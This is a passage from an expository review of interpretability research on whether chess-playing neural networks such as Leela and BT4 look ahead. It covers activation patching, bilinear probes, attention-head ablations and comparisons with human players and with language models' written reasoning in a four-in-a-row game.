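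Sandmann and colleagues' accounts chose their opening moves partly at random, which may also matter. In their tournament, T82 was about 900 points weaker when it chose every move this way, so even five such moves could weaken play considerably.

Their Lichess ratings for T82 also differ by about 200 points between bullet and blitz, although extra time doesn't improve the network's play without search. The difference must therefore come from the opponents, how each pool's ratings work, or chance. Comparisons within one tournament, such as those in the table, are a much better guide to what search adds.

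### Language models that write out their search

A language model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more before it answers. It runs once for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next run. When a model plays a game, its written reasoning often resembles a think-aloud protocol, with candidate moves, replies and evaluations.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models' planning in the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. They avoided chess because the models' training data includes so much about it that they might rely on memory. They held a tournament between 27 models and analysed the reasoning of the 14 whose full text was available, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They used another language model,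 GPT-5, to convert each of the 9,696 reasoning texts into a tree of the moves it mentioned, and checked a sample against trees drawn up by people.

Models that wrote out larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two settings, and it searched more and won more at the one that allowed longer reasoning. The longest line in a tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated that people plan four to six plies ahead. Considering more candidate moves was associated with winning more often, but looking further ahead made no difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates.

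They then tested whether the deeper parts of a tree affected the chosen move. One formula valued each candidate move by working back from the ends of its lines, as in the three-ply table of White and Black moves. A second used only the position immediately after the candidate move. The second formula predicted the choice better for every model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the second was right 1,236 times and the first 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people, whose moves were easier to predict with a search tree.

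This test depends on how the formulas judge a position. If their simple scores are less accurate deeper in the tree, the deep lines could look useless even to a player who used them well. Chen and colleagues therefore also intervened directly. They deleted parts of the written reasoning of three models and had each model choose again:

- Deleting the final statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2% of cases.
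- Deleting all discussion of the chosen move as well changed it in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.
- Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences brought the figure down to between 2.5% and 4.5%.
- Restoring the deeper lines too lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The reasoning clearly affects the choice, but the deeper lines add very little once the shallow discussion is there. However, a paragraph about the candidate move might already contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model reached by following a longer line. That line could have mattered when the model wrote the verdict, even if deleting it later changes nothing. Players in de Groot's protocols also carried forward a short verdict instead of a whole line.

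Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible for these models. If a model makes mistakes when it predicts the board several plies ahead, its conclusions about that board are unreliable. The weaker players in Campitelli's experiment had a similar problem, because they soon lost track of the pieces when following a line mentally.

The comparison between how far models and people look ahead is less certain than the finding about what drives the models' choices. Chen and colleagues took the models' search trees from the text they wrote, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's trees from their moves. People reported looking less far ahead than those estimates, so comparing what people say with what models write might show a smaller gap.

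## How Leela's network represents a future move

When players think aloud or language models write out their reasoning, researchers can read which lines came up. Leela's network leaves no such record. Between receiving a position and choosing a move, it produces only lists of numbers for the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in these lists by altering the numbers for single squares, switching off single links between squares, and training a small classifier to predict a future move from the numbers.

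Their running example is the knight sacrifice on g6, which ends with White's rook moving from d4 to h4 for mate. The rook can't reach h4 in the starting position because the knight on f4 blocks it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on this puzzle, it gave the knight sacrifice a probability of 70.7% and no other move more than 6%. If the network looks ahead here, that 70.7% should depend partly on information about the rook's later move to h4.

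Jenner and colleagues guessed that the earlier layers store a future move the way the policy head scores the present one, using the lists for its starting and target squares. If so, information about the mate should be in the lists for d4 or h4. They named these squares before testing them.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Look-ahead is unlikely to matter in every position, so Jenner and colleagues chose positions where it probably would. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from people's games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage. Lichess also supplies each puzzle's principal variation, which had to be at least three plies long.

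A network could still solve many of these puzzles with simple rules, such as taking an undefended piece. To remove the easy ones, Jenner and colleagues used a small Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the network they were studying. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The small network gives each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
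- The large network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply on the second ply at least 50%.

The first condition ensures that the puzzles are hard, and it excluded most of the puzzles that were rejected. The second lets the researchers know which line to look for, because a network that gets a puzzle wrong may be representing any of many wrong lines. The third makes the opponent's reply predictable. If Black had two equally good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single third ply to look for.

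About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. According to the paper, its authors set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the experimental results. But Jenner writes in the project's blog post that the first experiments, on ordinary puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects, and that filtering with the small network made the results "instantly cleaner". The early results therefore influenced the decision to filter this way, even if they did not influence the thresholds. This is acceptable in a study of whether look-ahead ever occurs, but it means that the effect sizes describe the positions where look-ahead is easiest to detect.

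### Replacing the numbers for one square

Testing whether the numbers for h4 matter requires changing them and seeing whether the network still plays the knight sacrifice. *Activation patching* takes the replacement numbers from a second run of the same network on a slightly different position, because random numbers could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to chess.

In the g6 puzzle, the difference is on h6. A pawn there would block the rook's check along the h-file, so the sacrifice would just lose a knight. The procedure has four steps:

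1. Run the network on the altered position and save every square's list after every layer.
2. Run the network on the original position as far as a chosen layer.
3. Replace one square's list with the list saved for the same square and layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the probability of the knight sacrifice with its usual value.

If the probability drops, the replaced list contained information that distinguishes the two positions and that later layers use. Testing every square after every layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 tests per puzzle.

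The result depends heavily on the choice of altered position. If it differs from the original in many ways, replacing almost any list will have an effect. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variations by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that brought the large network's probability for the correct move below 10% but barely changed the small network's assessment of that move. They also discarded variations that gave the player a much better position, since these often made another move very attractive, such as capturing the opponent's queen. From the rest, they chose the variation that changed the small network's output least. The test therefore targets information that the large network uses and the small one misses.

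Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a reduction in the *log odds* of the correct move. If the network gives the move probability *p*, then

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of zero. Subtracting 1.88 from the log odds divides the odds by about 6.6, whatever they were before. As the table shows, this lowers a 50% probability by more percentage points than a 90% probability. The middle column starts from the probability of the knight sacrifice.

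| Reduction in log odds | From 50% | From 70.7% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 58% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 35% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 27% | 58% |

In the g6 puzzle, the square with the largest effect changes across the layers. At first it is h6, because the two positions differ only there. In the last layers it is g6, because the policy head scores the knight move partly from the list for that square. Both results follow from how the network works and would hold with or without look-ahead. In the middle layers, however, the most important square is h4, which is empty. Neither the knight nor the pawn that captures the knight moves there, but the rook will give mate from h4 two plies after the knight sacrifice.

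The same sequence appears in the averages for all 22,500 puzzles. After layer 10 (the eleventh of 15, since numbering starts at zero), replacing the list for the third ply's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third plies. They chose that square separately for each puzzle, and its average effect was 0.55.

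This comparison is demanding because every puzzle has some squares that matter for ordinary reasons, such as the one next to a trapped king, and the researchers could look at the results before picking whichever of the 61 other squares had the largest effect. They had to name the third ply's target square beforehand, and its effect was still more than three times as large. As Jenner argued in the interview with Filan, the third ply's target squares are therefore unlikely to matter only for such general reasons.

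The average combines puzzles with large effects and puzzles with none. Jenner told Filan that the team had examined some of the puzzles without an effect and could explain many of them away, but added that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers".

Only the square where the third ply ends has this unusual importance, not the square where it starts (d4 in the example), although the policy head uses both to score a move. Cruz found the same in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, after sorting puzzles by whether their moves share starting squares. The opponent's reply also has little effect when it goes to a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may not have to calculate them, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look any worse. In the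 table of White and Black moves, for example, removing Black's best reply to A would raise the value of A, and White would still play it.

Patching shows that the list for h4 contains information that affects the choice of the knight move, but not what that information is. It could be that the rook gives mate there, or only that the h-file is open. A network that had memorised the whole tactic as a pattern would also need to check whether it works on this board, so it could produce the same result. This objection applies to several of these experiments.

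### The link from h4 to g6

Information on h4 has to reach f4 or g6 to influence the knight move. To find the attention heads that carry it, Jenner and colleagues patched each of the 360 heads in turn, replacing its output with the output from the altered position. One head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that moves information from the third ply's target square to the first ply's, which in the g6 puzzle means from h4 to g6. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

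A large weight doesn't prove that the information matters, so Jenner and colleagues set this single weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to about 18%. Keeping this weight and setting the other 4,095 in the same attention head to zero had a much smaller effect.

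The paper describes this head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from the square of a later move in the line to the square of an earlier one. The network itself processes all 64 squares at once, and nothing in it runs backwards. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third ply's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first ply's target square matters most after layer 12, where this head copies the information.

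The head is only a partial explanation. In most puzzles, removing the link lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, while patching the third ply's target square lowers them by 1.88 on average. Other heads presumably carry some of the information, or carry it by way of other squares. Jenner and colleagues say they may not have found all the heads like L12H12.

The results were similar for the value head, with the log odds of winning measured instead of those of the correct move. L12H12 had an average effect of 0.49, about as large as for the policy head, though another attention head in the last layer stood out more. This adds little independent support, because the value and policy heads are small and take their input from the same 15 layers, so anything that happens in those layers is likely to affect both.

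### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 could explain how information about the mate gets from h4 to g6, but not how the network works out that a rook on h4 would be strong. To explain that, Jenner and colleagues studied heads whose weights resemble the moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away.

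Leela's network has 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, identified from their attention weights in random positions. These 78 heads, out of 360 in total, are spread fairly evenly over the layers. There seem to be few or no queen heads, possibly because the rook and bishop heads together cover the queen's moves. Pawns are more complicated because they move and capture differently, and different heads seem to handle the two.

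Such heads would help the network understand the current position, since a rook on d4 attacks along its rank and file. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network also uses them to work out what a piece would attack after a future move. For a rook that might later move to h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 along the fourth rank and the h-file, including to the king on h8.

They tested this by blocking everything that the relevant heads carry away from the third ply's target square. In the g6 puzzle, this would mean zeroing all the weights in the 29 rook heads that carry information from h4 to other squares, except the link from h4 to d4. They kept that link so that the network could still represent the rook's move itself and would lose only the information about what the rook would do after arriving.

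The g6 puzzle illustrates the method but was not part of this experiment. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles with more than three plies, because a checkmate on the third ply has no further consequences to work out. Blocking the heads lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same heads on a random square, or blocking the heads for other types of piece, had little effect.

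The comparison between types of piece is the more informative of the two. The damage from blocking the knight, bishop or rook heads at the third ply's target square depends on which piece will arrive there two plies later, even though that piece is still standing somewhere else. If the square mattered only because it was a busy part of the board, blocking the knight and bishop heads there should do about as much damage as blocking the rook heads. The difference is difficult to explain if the network uses only the current relations between pieces.

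However, if the piece could move from the third ply's target square to the first ply's, the blocked weights include a direct link between the two squares. The ablation then removes some of the information passing back to the first move, as well as whatever the network uses to examine the consequences of the third. A large drop in log odds therefore shows that the third ply matters to the choice, but not which of these two functions the network has lost. As Jenner and colleagues point out, the heads surely do many other jobs. Plenty of heads that don't specialise in one piece may also contribute to look-ahead.

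### Predicting the third ply from the network's numbers

In the third experiment, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third ply. The probe compares two lists of numbers, because L12H12's behavior had suggested that the network links the first ply's target square to the third's. Probes for concepts such as "open file" usually take one list and output yes or no.

Let *h*(*y*) be the list of 768 numbers for square *y* after some layer, and let *t*₁ be the first ply's target square, which is g6 in the example. The probe gives every square the score

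score(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*₁)) + *c*.

*U* and *V* are grids of adjustable numbers that shorten each list from 768 numbers to 32. The dot means the same as in the policy head's formula, and *c* is an adjustable constant. The formula is called *bilinear* because, apart from the constant, the score is proportional to each list when the other stays the same. An attention head calculates its weights in much the same way.

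The probe then turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

probability of *y* = e^score(*y*) / (sum of e^score over all 64 squares).

In the g6 puzzle, the first probe should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe, with the same formula but its own *U*, *V* and *c*, uses that result to predict the square the piece comes from, here d4. Together the two squares specify the move.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Their paper sometimes gives this figure for the whole move and sometimes for its target square. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same selection rules and got an accuracy of 90%. They also repeated the experiments on puzzles that the network gets wrong.

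A probe with nearly 50,000 adjustable numbers might learn to solve the puzzles by itself, using the positions of the pieces. To check this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. Its accuracy was 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from picking a square at random, because even an untrained network passes on some information about where the pieces are. The probe on the trained network scored 77 percentage points higher, and that difference must come from what the network learned in training.

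This comparison doesn't show that the network learned to look ahead. Training also teaches it which squares are under attack, which pieces are undefended and where a check is possible. In a position with a weak king, those facts alone might leave only a few plausible squares for the third ply. A better comparison would use a network that has learned a good deal about chess but can't solve these puzzles. Little Demon 2 would be an obvious choice, but the paper reports no probe of it.

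Like the probes for chess concepts, this probe can't show whether the network uses the information. Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the network's numbers often made it play worse, but that other changes weakened its play similarly. The team also had no result in which adding such a direction made the network switch to a different chosen move. Jenner said the probe result alone would be suggestive but very hard to interpret.

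Patching has the reverse problem. It shows that the numbers for h4 affect the choice of move, but not what they mean. The two methods are much more convincing together. The square with the unexpected influence is also the one the probe can identify as the target of the third ply, and L12H12 provides a route from that square to the target of the first ply. A blog post called *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes that this evidence reveals an algorithm for looking ahead.

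### How the choice of puzzles affects the results

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two plies end on the same square, as in the g6 puzzle, where the pawn takes the knight. Before the selection, the figure was 47%. Jenner and colleagues did not intend this increase. It probably happened because the small network has particular trouble with sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it could solve left a higher proportion of sacrifices.

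The difference matters because the effects are generally weaker when the first two plies end on different squares. Most of the findings still hold in those puzzles, but the one about L12H12 does not. Removing the link from the third ply's target square to the first ply's has less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links. Jenner and colleagues also tried removing the link to the second ply's target square, in case the information goes there instead, but the effect was even smaller.

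Cruz divided the same dataset more finely, and found that the important heads depend on where the moves end. For puzzles with exactly three plies, the results were as follows:

| Where the three plies end | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|
| First two on one square, third elsewhere (as in the g6 puzzle) | L12H12, with an average effect of 0.73 |
| All three on the same square | Two heads in layer 11 |
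| First on one square, second and third on another | None stands out |
| Three different squares | None stands out |

An effect of 0.73 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. Cruz also found that the link from the third ply to the first matters more when the line ends in checkmate. The g6 puzzle has both a sacrifice and a mate, so it is close to an ideal case for L12H12. The head also contributes to some longer lines, but it doesn't seem to be a general mechanism for connecting any future move with the present one. Nobody has yet identified how the information gets back to the first move when all three plies end on different squares.

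The selection also makes it hard to say how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Replying to a comment on the blog post, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. The team did not measure this systematically. Jenner's best guess, given to Filan, is that some look-ahead always happens, because parts of a network probably can't be switched off completely, but that simpler rules often settle the choice. When they do, removing the look-ahead would change nothing, and these methods would miss it.

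Requiring the network to solve each puzzle has a similar drawback. It lets the researchers look for the correct line, but a dataset of solved puzzles can't show how often look-ahead leads the network to a bad move. The Swiss expert who examined b4 for nine plies was looking ahead and still chose badly. If the network had done the same on a puzzle, Jenner and colleagues would have discarded that puzzle.

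### Following one line or comparing several

Each puzzle has one winning move and one predictable reply, so there is only one line to find. This made the experiments possible, but it also prevents them from showing whether the network compares lines. A network that examined only the knight sacrifice could produce every result described here, and so could one that evaluated ten candidate moves. Jenner and colleagues list this among the study's main limits, along with the lack of a precise account of how the look-ahead works.

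Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that exclude positions like de Groot's position A. In position A, the first two plies of the winning line also end on the same square, but White's best continuation depends on which of three pieces Black recaptures with. They therefore did not test whether the network could handle this difficulty.

Jenner told Filan that the team had set up a few positions by hand in which either of two moves would start a mating sequence. When they interfered with one of the moves, the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate dropped by more than the two separate effects would suggest, as one would expect if the network needs only one of the mates to work. The team didn't publish the result because they had no reliable way to find enough positions of this kind.

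## How far ahead the network looks and how it treats alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line and stopped at the third ply. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods (patching, probing and ablation) to the same network, but studied longer lines and puzzles with two promising first moves.

### Labelling a line by its squares

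Cruz labels a line by the squares where its plies end. The first square is 1, each new square gets the next digit, and a repeated square keeps its digit. The first two plies of the knight sacrifice both end on g6 and the third ends on h4, so the line is 112. A line whose plies end on any three different squares is 123.

A ply that ends on the same square as the previous one captures the piece that has just moved. In a 112 line, the player first moves a piece, often as a sacrifice, and the opponent takes it at once. A 122 line ends with the player taking the piece the opponent has just moved. In 11223, the opponent captures on both of its moves, and the player then moves to a third square.

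Cruz took the three-ply and five-ply lines from Jenner and colleagues' dataset and selected about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles from the full Lichess collection of four million. Cruz left out groups with fewer than 50 puzzles. Grouping the puzzles matters because the results differ so much between groups that an overall average would not describe any of them well.

### The fifth and seventh plies

In most of the five-ply groups, replacing the list for the fifth ply's target square makes the correct first move less likely. The size of the effect depends on how the line ends:

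| Label | The last two plies | Effect of patching the fifth ply's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | Opponent takes the piece that has just moved, player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | Both go to new squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | Opponent moves to a new square, player captures there | Barely visible |

Cruz found the same order at the third ply, where the effect is largest for 112, smaller for 123 and smallest for 122. At the seventh ply the order holds only partly. The effect is weak when the player captures the piece that has just moved, possibly because such captures are easy to see. The altered positions barely affect the small network, so the alterations may seldom change anything as simple as a capture.

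The evidence for the seventh ply is much weaker. Patching its target square has a small effect in most groups, which makes it harder to rule out that the square matters for some reason other than look-ahead, such as being next to the king. Probes trained on 1123456 puzzles get less accurate the further ahead the move is, and for the seventh ply they do only slightly better than the same probes on a network with random parameters. Cruz concludes that seven plies is close to the network's limit.

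The seven-ply puzzles could also make the network seem to look less far ahead than it does. To get enough of them, Cruz relaxed the selection rules so that the opponent's first reply no longer had to be predictable and the network had to give at least 50% probability only to the first three plies of the solution. In some of these puzzles, the network may have been representing a different continuation by the seventh ply, and a probe for the puzzle's solution would count this as a failure.

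BT4, a newer and larger Leela network than the one Cruz studied, often finds the first steps of even longer solutions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested it without search on Lichess puzzles that end in checkmate. It solved 97.0% of mates in two (three plies), 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five (nine plies). This is limited evidence that BT4 looks that far ahead, because the right first move is often a check that drives the king into the open, and a network could choose it for that reason alone.

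### The same head at different distances

L12H12, the attention head that carries information from h4 to g6 in the knight sacrifice, does the same between other squares in longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth ply's target square to the target squares of the first and third plies. In a few seven-ply groups, it plays a small role in carrying information from the seventh ply's target square to the first's.

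Cruz proposes that the head responds to a pattern of squares regardless of where in the line it occurs. The head responds most when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere, less when all three moves go to different squares, and not at all when the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved. The pattern may cover plies 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. If it occurs twice, as in 11223, the later occurrence usually counts for more.

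This would make the head fairly general, since it would not need separate machinery for each distance. But there are exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, the head mostly links the square of the third ply to that of the first, even though the pattern occurs late in the line. In 12344 puzzles, Cruz could not tell what the head was doing, and in two of the seven-ply groups it seems to connect squares outside the solution.

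The direct link from the fifth ply's square to the first's also differs from the three-ply table of White and Black moves, where a value travels back one ply at a time. An attention head makes all its copies at once, so anything L12H12 brings from the fifth ply's square to the third ply's square can reach the first ply's square only through the two remaining layers. The direct link avoids that delay but skips the step at which the opponent would choose a reply.

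Other heads seem to complement L12H12. L12H17 matters more in lines that don't end in mate, and L13H3 plays a smaller part. Sandmann and colleagues tested these heads on puzzles where the network favours the right move in a middle layer but plays a different one, and found that L12H17 and L13H3 behave much like L12H12. Cutting the relevant link in both L13H3 and L12H12 does more damage than cutting it in L12H12 alone, so one head partly makes up for the loss of the other. Two heads in layer 11, which stood out when Cruz patched puzzles with all three plies on one square, had no visible effect in this test.

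### The missing replies

When the opponent's reply goes to a square that no other move in the line uses, patching that square has little direct effect in any of Cruz's groups, at either the second or the fourth ply. Yet probes can predict these replies well. The small effect is odd for a system that looks ahead, because the value of a line depends on the opponent's best reply.

Besides the explanations that Jenner and colleagues offered, the method itself may be partly responsible. Patching can reveal only information that differs between the original position and the altered one. In the knight sacrifice, the extra pawn on h6 stops the rook's mate, but Black would still take the knight. When the reply is the same in both positions, the list for its square may hardly change, so swapping one copy for the other would do nothing even if the network relied on that list.

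The probe results are also weaker evidence than they seem. On the network with random parameters, the probes did notably better for the first two plies than for later ones, so part of their success with the second ply comes from the position itself. In 12345 puzzles, the fourth ply was harder to predict than the fifth. This may be because the selection rules make only the opponent's first reply predictable, and on the fourth ply the opponent may have several reasonable moves that all allow the same answer. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the network considers moves out of order.

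Cruz suggests that the network uses the opponent's replies in some indirect way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect, which may well be right. So far, there is good evidence that the network uses the player's own later moves, but much less that it works out how the opponent will respond to them.

### Comparing depth in players and in the network

The seventh ply is the player's own fourth move. The Swiss masters' longest lines on position A averaged nine plies, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the network looks almost as far ahead as a master.

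| | Thinking aloud | Patching | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A line that the player says | A later square that affects the first move | A later move that a classifier can predict |
| Must the line be correct? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it affect the choice? | No | Yes | No |
| Positions | A few, often the same for all players | Many selected puzzles | Many selected puzzles |

The Swiss expert's depth count includes all nine plies of the b4 line, even though b4 was a poor move, whereas a network's count includes only plies from the known solution. However, a master who sees a familiar mate may stop talking several plies before the end, which would make the human count too low.

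The network's figure is also an average over a group of puzzles, whereas a player's longest line, such as the 39 plies of the grandmaster in Campitelli's study, is the maximum in one position. If the network occasionally looked much further than seven plies, Cruz's averages would not show it.

A fairer comparison would give players and the network the same pairs of positions that differ in one detail, which matters only at the fifth or seventh ply. Someone who plays the sacrifice in one position and rejects it in the other has taken that detail into account, whether or not they can say so. This measure would still be imperfect, because a player could have learned to treat the detail as a warning sign without looking ahead.

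### Two lines in one forward pass

To find out whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz looked for three-ply puzzles with two plausible lines. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up in each line. One of the lines had to be the solution, neither could be a mate, and the player's four target squares had to be different. Only 609 of the four million puzzles qualified, and the four groups with published plots contain 267 of them.

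If the two lines are A and B, patching the target square of B's first move makes A's first move more likely, and vice versa, as expected. More interestingly, patching the square of B's third ply often has the same effect. This suggests that the network had used the follow-up in B to support B's first move, and that A's first move becomes more likely when this support is removed. L12H12 also seems to treat the lines separately, linking the third ply to the first within each line but not across them.

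The result is good evidence that the network can look ahead along two lines in a single forward pass. It does not show that the network compares them inside its layers, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so one move's probability rises automatically when another's falls. Suppose that moves A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching cuts B's weight to a quarter and leaves the other weights unchanged, A rises to 45 / (45 + 11.25 + 10), or about 68%, even though the network's score for A is the same. Cruz measured changes in log odds, which mix this automatic gain with any real change in A's score. Measuring A's score before it is converted to a probability would separate the two.

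There are also signs that the network doesn't always keep the lines separate. The Lichess puzzles contained no 112 positions in which the network's top two moves both led to mate in two, so Cruz composed some. In these, L12H12 also linked the third ply of one line to the first ply of the other, and the network sometimes chose neither mate. In another puzzle, the same sacrifice allowed two mates on the third ply, and both seemed to add support for the sacrifice. A search would take the better continuation and ignore the other, since a second mate doesn't make the sacrifice any better. However, this is only one puzzle, picked because it showed the largest effect.

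### What supports each candidate move

Lin and colleagues studied alternatives by working backward from a candidate move to find everything inside BT4 that affected its probability.

Each layer of the network has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The individual numbers in either part usually mix several meanings. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute to reproduce each part's output using only 30 active units per square out of 16,384. With so few active at once, each unit, which they call a *feature*, tends to stand for something recognisable, such as an enemy knight or a square where the player's queen could give mate. Three chess players rated the features as much more consistent than the network's original units. The substitutes are approximations, and those for attention in the middle layers miss a good deal of what the originals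 do.

The researchers use the term "reasoning pathway" for a diagram of the features that most influence a move and the links between them. To build one, they removed each active feature in turn and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features, then measured how much removing an earlier one changed the later ones.

One of these pathways is for a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. It includes features for the rook's attack from h4, a link that carries this information back to g6, and a feature for the h7 pawn's control of g6. The mate therefore influences the sacrifice in much the same way in a different network, examined with a different method, although here the link back to g6 is in the last layer.

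They then compared the pathways for the network's top two moves in many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of 100 features are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (top move leads by at least 80 percentage points) | 1.63% | 3 |
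| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Undecided (lead of at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features picked at random | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature from one move's pathway changed later features in that pathway by 67.1% on average, but changed those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

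Part of this separation follows from the design of the network. The policy head scores each move from its starting and target squares, and Lin and colleagues found that in the later layers the influential features are mostly on those squares. If they count the same feature on two squares as two features, moves to different squares will have largely separate pathways however the network chooses between them. The higher overlap for moves from the same square fits this explanation. In confident positions, the second-choice move has a probability of at most 10%, so it is hardly a serious alternative. The undecided positions are more relevant, and even there most features belong to only one move.

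### A missed mate in one

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. Its top move, at 35.8%, is taking a knight on g7 with a pawn, and it gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

The network has much of the information it needs. Three features carry information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square, and blocking them lowers the mate's probability to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends. It is active on g7 but not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. When Lin and colleagues copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%.

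White's own pawn on g2 mattered far more. Taking it off the board raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues trace this effect to features concerned with defence, and argue that the network gives them too much weight.

Each move's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so a move becomes more likely when the scores of its alternatives fall. Without the g2 pawn, the mate's score rises from 2.04 to 3.59, while the pawn capture's score falls from 2.26 to −2.29 and the queen capture's from 1.95 to −1.42. Even if the mate's own score had not changed, the captures' lower scores would have raised its probability from 28.8% to about 73%, which is most of its actual gain.

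### Does this amount to search?

Influence between alternatives isn't enough to show search, since any network that turns scores into probabilities will have it. But picking the highest score is arguably a comparison. If each move's score reflected how its line turns out against the best defence, picking the highest would be a search in the sense used here, even though the comparison happened only at the output.

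There is not enough evidence that the network meets that condition. The scores depend partly on later moves, as Cruz's two-line puzzles show, but nobody has found values for the ends of the lines or a step that picks the opponent's best reply. The missed mate also counts against the idea, because a search that compared outcomes even one ply ahead would never rank a pawn capture above checkmate. BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one, so this failure is rare, but it suggests that a move's score adds up many considerations and that ending the game is only one of them.

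Comparing moves explicitly also improves the network's accuracy. Monroe and colleagues found that their newest Leela network solved 93.5% of puzzles with the policy head's top move and 97.2% when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best, which cut the share of failures by more than half. The second method uses many more forward passes and looks one ply further, so this isn't a clean test of how well the network compares moves internally, but a network that already compared outcomes well should have gained less.

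Jenner's unpublished experiment on a few hand-made positions may be the best hint that the network really compares alternatives. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high until the team had interfered with both of two mating lines. Moves don't compete for a share of that estimate, so one move's automatic gain when another is suppressed can't explain the result.

### Side by side or in turn

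Players seem to examine lines one after another, as Prins did when he kept returning to Bxd5. He used what he learned from one line to decide where to look next, but he had to rebuild the position each time.

The network avoids this rebuilding. It updates all 64 squares together, so it can develop information about two lines in the same layers. But it has little opportunity to use what it finds in one line to redirect its work on another. L12H12 delivers its information in the thirteenth of 15 layers, so if that information showed the favoured move to be a mistake, the network would have only two layers left to find a better one.

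Considering several lines at once also creates a problem that players don't have. The network keeps one list of numbers per square, and different lines may need the same square for different purposes. In position A, any of three black pieces may end up on d5. Prins could imagine one of them there, work out what followed, and then replace it with another, but the network would have to represent all three possibilities in the list for d5 at once. Cruz required the two lines to use different squares, so the test doesn't show whether the network can keep lines separate when they share a square.

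## How the network's choice changes from layer to layer

The policy head normally runs once, on the last layer's output. Sandmann and colleagues also ran it after every earlier layer to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. The top-ranked move often changes several times between layers, and in thousands of puzzles the winning move ranks first after an earlier layer but not after the last one.

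### Reading a move early

This method, the *logit lens*, is named after the scores ("logits") that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. To find the network's choice after layer 10, Sandmann and colleagues ran it normally through that layer. They then set to zero everything the remaining layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the lists between layers, and let the policy head choose a move. The method requires no retraining.

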